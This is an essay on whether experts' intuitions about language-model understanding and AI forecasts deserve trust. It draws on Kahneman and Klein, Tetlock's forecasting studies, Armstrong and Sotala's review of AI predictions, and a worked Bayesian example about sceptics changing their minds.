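Many opinions about machine understanding begin as a feeling. A researcher reads a few pages of a model's output, senses a mind at work or the absence of one, and looks for arguments afterwards. Psychologists have found that whether an experienced person's intuition deserves trust depends on the task as much as on the person.

### Kahneman and Klein's two conditions

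Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started with opposing views of expert intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders, who made good decisions in burning buildings without comparing options. Kahneman had once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, but results from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless. They expected to disagree, but over several years they found that they mostly agreed.

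Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, conclude that skilled intuition needs a regular environment, where noticeable signs reliably predict what happens next, and long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in one intensive care unit could tell that a newborn was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. Infections have early signs, and nurses soon learn whether the baby was ill. Stock picking lacks such reliable signs, because if public information showed that a share would rise, its price would already have risen.

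People who lack the skill still have intuitions, and these feel no different from skilled ones. Kahneman and Klein therefore consider confidence a poor guide to accuracy. Often people have answered an easier question than the one they were asked. For example, people who are told that a student could read fluently at age four tend to guess that her university grades are as impressive as her early reading, although the two are only loosely related.

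Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected the patients himself and his hunches kept coming true.

### Judging whether a model understands

Nobody ever finds out whether they were right that a model understands something, because no test settles the question and researchers don't agree on what such a test would measure. These judgments therefore fail the feedback condition almost completely, however much experience the judge has.

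Everyone has practice at judging people. A teacher who thinks a pupil has grasped fractions finds out at the next test whether that was right. A clear explanation is good evidence that a pupil understands, because people who can explain fractions can usually do the sums too. It may be weaker evidence that a language model understands. The models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested in 2025 defined concepts correctly and then misclassified about 27% of the examples. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for skill that covers some of a professional's tasks but not others. For example, an auditor may be excellent with unpaid invoices and poor at spotting fraud. Similarly, linguists are experts at judging grammar, but they developed that skill with human speakers, so it may not extend to judging what language models understand.

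Some of the feedback people get from chatbots, like the doctor's, seems to confirm what they already believe. Someone who believes a chatbot is conscious may ask about its inner life and get a moving answer, because the chatbot was trained on thousands of stories about conscious robots. A sceptic who tries prompt after prompt and saves the foolish answers will feel just as sure of being right.

Expert intuition is more reliable on narrower questions. An experiment can show within days whether a network keeps track of an Othello board, and a researcher who has run many such experiments could develop a good sense of what the next one will find. Anyone with a model-based account of understanding can break the large question of whether language models understand into questions like this. Experts get no feedback on the claim that no text-trained system could ever understand, so readers should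 judge the argument for it and give little weight to how obvious it feels to an expert.

### Judging next year's models

Forecasts about the next models get much better feedback. If a forecast names a test and a date, the result comes on that date and is usually clear. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Dan Gardner and the psychologist Philip Tetlock give the example of weather forecasters, who make explicit predictions, get clear and timely feedback, and are among the best calibrated of all professions.

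Weather forecasters practise every day, but an AI researcher who has made one set of predictions a year since GPT-3 has had about six rounds. It is also unclear how regular the environment is. For some years the main pattern was that larger models scored higher. Then developers found that training models to reason at length also raised scores, so a researcher can learn one pattern well and then find that another has become more important. I expect AI researchers' intuition to be worth something, but much less than a nurse's.

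The people with the best conditions for developing reliable intuition may be those who use one model all day, because they learn within seconds whether it can do what they asked. Their sense of what that model can do is probably very good, but part of it goes out of date when the next model appears.

When the available signs predict an outcome only weakly, simple formulas often beat people. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared professionals' judgments with mechanical ones. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the professionals in 8, with no difference in the other 65. Formulas have this advantage largely because they give the same answer to the same case every time. For predicting next year's test scores, the obvious formula is a trend line, and an expert who can't beat it adds little. But a formula also needs conditions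 to stay much the same, which is unlikely in AI.

### Tetlock's study of political experts

The best-known study of expert forecasting is Tetlock's, published as a book in 2005. According to Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on politics and economics. He asked them for probabilities on subjects inside and outside their fields, and had 82,361 forecasts by 2003. Gardner and Tetlock count about 28,000 predictions, probably because they count one per question and most questions had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, gaining it or staying where it was.

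The political experts Philip Tetlock studied barely did better at forecasting than well-informed people from other fields, and simple rules such as predicting more of the same did slightly better than the average expert. The experts were also overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that events they gave a 90% chance happened about 70% of the time.

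Experts' style of thinking mattered more than their credentials. Borrowing from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock distinguished hedgehogs, who explain everything with one big idea, from foxes, who draw on many ideas and doubt them all a little. The foxes were more accurate. According to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a blog post about Tetlock's book, the best foxes' predictions explained 20% of the variation in outcomes, while the worst hedgehogs' explained less than 7%. Hedgehogs did worse inside their own fields than outside them. This is a reason to be wary of any view of language models that follows from one principle, whether that form can't yield meaning or that scale solves everything.

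The economist Bryan Caplan, who admires the book, objected in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* that the questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps". Tetlock had left out the easy questions, on which experts would have beaten random guessing by a wide margin. The laypeople he tested, psychology students at Berkeley, did far worse than the experts and worse than chance. So the study gives no reason to prefer a layperson's hunch about AI to a researcher's.

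Kahneman and Klein read the results as showing that long-range political forecasting is impossible, but Tetlock doesn't go that far. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that reached up to 25 years ahead. The score was (f − x)², where f is the probability given and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. On which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and the other forecasters 0.057. On changes to national borders, the two groups did about the same, with specialists at 0.097 and the others at 0.092. Only 15 of the 47 forecasters counted as specialists on nuclear weapons, so that result is fragile, but it suggests that expertise can help on one long-range question and not on another, even in the same field.

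In *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011), Gardner and Tetlock also conceded that the study had not captured how well experts make conditional forecasts, which say what will follow if something else happens. Many of the claims researchers make about language models are conditional forecasts, such as predictions about what a system will lack if it trains only on text.

### Armstrong and Sotala's study of AI predictions

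Stuart Armstrong (not the Armstrong who reviewed Tetlock's book) and Kaj Sotala applied this kind of scrutiny to AI in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). They used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for machines matching human intelligence. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, and these years were often 50 years apart. Of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 labelled as non-expert. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and they looked much like the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that neither experts nor non-experts showed any skill at predicting when human-level AI would arrive.

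They also tested the popular theory that researchers expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. The theory did not hold up, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life.

The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded how each person reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one of the options. Ray Kurzweil and four other people appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by who made them.

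| Who made the prediction | Human-level AI in 10–25 years | In more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The data are very sparse, but the groups clearly differ. People who had chosen to work on general AI expected it soonest. AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's correction, thinks this is partly because optimists are more likely to become experts. It also thinks optimistic predictions are more likely to get published.

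After the correction, the dates are still widely spread and still cluster around 20 years away. The cluster is weaker evidence of error than it looks, because a prediction made in 2010 that AI was 16 to 25 years away gives a date between 2026 and 2035 and may still come true.

Armstrong and Sotala's warning about insight has also held up. They argued that people can estimate how long hard work will take but not when somebody will have a new idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unsolved for so long that they thought it "probably isn't right on the cusp of being solved". Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had given AI an even chance of solving such a problem only by about 2050.

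### Biases in both directions

Hofstadter defined the ELIZA effect in 1995 as people's tendency to "read far more understanding than is warranted" into words that a computer strings together (quoted in Dillon 2019, *'The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers'*). Weizenbaum reported in 1966 that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA wasn't human. He later remarked, as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, that brief contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". His secretary was affected even though she had watched him build ELIZA, so knowing how a program works is not much protection. But to show that someone has read in more understanding "than is warranted", you have to know how much the program really has, which is the point in dispute.

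Researchers can also mislead themselves with names. Drew McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, called such names wishful mnemonics. A programmer who labels a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is assuming what they have to prove. *wishful mnemonics* (2023), a web page on the idea, reproduces McDermott's remedy, which was to call the loop G0034 and see whether anyone still believed that it understood something. Melanie Mitchell revived the phrase in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), which examines why AI researchers are so often overconfident. In a talk that year, summarized in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), she gave the example of a program that extracts information from texts. People naturally say that the program is reading, and then suppose that it does what humans do when they read.

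"World model" and "reasoning" carry the same risk today, as do "parrot" and "autocomplete", which assume the opposite answer. McDermott's remedy works on all four terms. For example, the main result about Othello-GPT can still be stated without "world model", by saying that changing certain numbers in the network changed its moves to fit a different board.

Sceptics can raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. Chess seemed to need general intelligence until Deep Blue won, and then it seemed mechanical. Sometimes sceptics raise the standard because they have learned something, as the way Deep Blue won was a good reason to think that chess needs less intelligence than Hofstadter had supposed. The change is more suspect when the only objection to the old test is that a machine has passed it. Enthusiasts can also set the standard too low. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI,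 announced that there were already machines that think, learn and create.

People on both sides also have a personal stake in the answer. A company sells more if customers believe its product understands them, and employees who own shares benefit too. A linguist who has spent 30 years on theories of grammar has reason to hope that a text predictor hasn't learned grammar without those theories. A well-known critic of AI gets invitations because of the criticism. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that broadcasters prefer guests who claim to know more than they do, which rewards confident people on both sides.

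These motives are a reason to check someone's argument, but they don't show that it is wrong. Tetlock and colleagues expected specialists on nuclear weapons to exaggerate the danger that the weapons would spread, since that would make their work seem more important. The specialists did overestimate it, but by less than everyone else.

### How much one reversal should count

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that the best current models understand language, in some sense that the observer has fixed in advance. A respected sceptic then announces a change of mind about that same claim. All the numbers here are invented. If the models do understand, say there was a 30% chance that this sceptic would come round this year. If they don't, there was still a 10% chance, because fluent text can fool anybody. By Bayes' rule, the observer's new probability is

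(0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.67.

The observer's update depends on the ratio of 30% to 10%. One reversal was three times as likely if the models understand, so it triples the observer's odds that they do. A long-standing believer who repeats the old view is much less informative. If believers would do that 98% of the time when they are right and 95% of the time when they are wrong, the observer should move from 40% to about 41%.

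Sceptics who don't change their minds are also evidence. Each one multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If the observer follows ten independent sceptics and only one changes their mind, the probability falls from 40% to about 17%.

Newspapers rarely report that a professor hasn't changed their mind. Suppose journalists follow ten sceptics and publish a story about one reversal if at least one of them changes sides. The observer then learns only that there was at least one reversal among the ten. The chance of that is 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰) if the models understand and 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰) if they don't, so the observer's confidence that the models understand should rise from 40% to only about 50%. If the journalists were following 50 sceptics, at least one reversal was almost certain either way, and the observer should stay at 40%.

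Suppose that five sceptics all reverse in the month after a company releases a new model, and that the observer knows there were no other sceptics to watch. If the five had reached their conclusions independently, their reversals would multiply the odds that the models understand by 3⁵, or 243, and the observer would be over 99% sure. But they all saw the same model, and in the extreme case the release is either so striking that all five reverse or so dull that none do. The chance of a striking release is then 30% if the models understand and 10% if they don't, so five reversals are exactly as much evidence as one, and the observer should be 67% sure.

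The truth is probably in between. Suppose the release has a 50% chance of being striking if the models understand and a 25% chance if they don't. Sceptics reverse only if it is striking, and each then separately has a 60% chance of reversing if the models understand and a 40% chance if they don't. Each sceptic's overall chances of reversing are still 30% and 10%, but five reversals now bring the observer's confidence that the models understand to about 91%.

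An observer who has also tried the new model should adjust their estimate even less, because their own 40% already reflects some of the evidence that persuaded the sceptics, and that evidence shouldn't be counted twice. Several of the best-documented reversals were revised forecasts of what models can do. If the same is true of these sceptics, the likelihood ratio for understanding may be barely above one.

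### Are the experts at fault?

Changing one's mind is often a sign of competence. A researcher who doubted that GPT-2 understood language and credits a 2026 model with some understanding may have been right both times. Tetlock says that people are usually too slow to change their minds. He compared how far his experts revised their estimates after a surprising event with how far Bayes' rule required. According to online notes on his book *Expert Political Judgment*, foxes moved 59% of the required distance and hedgehogs 19%, and hedgehogs sometimes moved in the wrong direction. In the example with one sceptic, the observer should go from 40% to 67%. A typical fox would stop at about 56% and a typical hedgehog at 45%.

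Another defence of the experts is that many of them weren't forecasting. A philosopher who says that symbol manipulation isn't understanding is making a claim about concepts. The claim doesn't say what models will do by a certain date, and no test score contradicts it. It would be unfair to count it as a failed prediction just because a model later won a medal.

Armstrong and Sotala have a good reply to that. They accept that some versions of the Chinese room argument seem to yield no predictions, since even a machine that behaved exactly like a person wouldn't refute them. But they ask us to imagine two projects, one building an AI from algorithms and the other from modified human brains. Anyone persuaded by Searle would think the brain project more likely to produce something that seems conscious, because it is easier to seem conscious if you are. So the argument affects what its supporters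 expect to see, even if it doesn't logically require those expectations. They later made Searle's paper one of five case studies in a follow-up with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which Armstrong summarizes in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*.

Bender and Koller's argument is a clearer case because they stated some of the expectations themselves, such as the one about adding three and five. That expectation was wrong, which should lower a reader's confidence in whatever led them to it, even if their definition of meaning still holds.

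Armstrong and Sotala warn against abusing this method. Critics can easily attribute predictions to an opponent who never made them, and much of what people say the stochastic parrots paper predicted isn't in it. A fair critic would hold people only to expectations they stated or acted on. Marcus did both in 2020, when he took GPT-2's mistakes as a reason to consider investing in other approaches. Someone who claims that models lack understanding but has never drawn any such conclusion from it has made no failed prediction, but also can't use the claim to predict the next model's mistakes.
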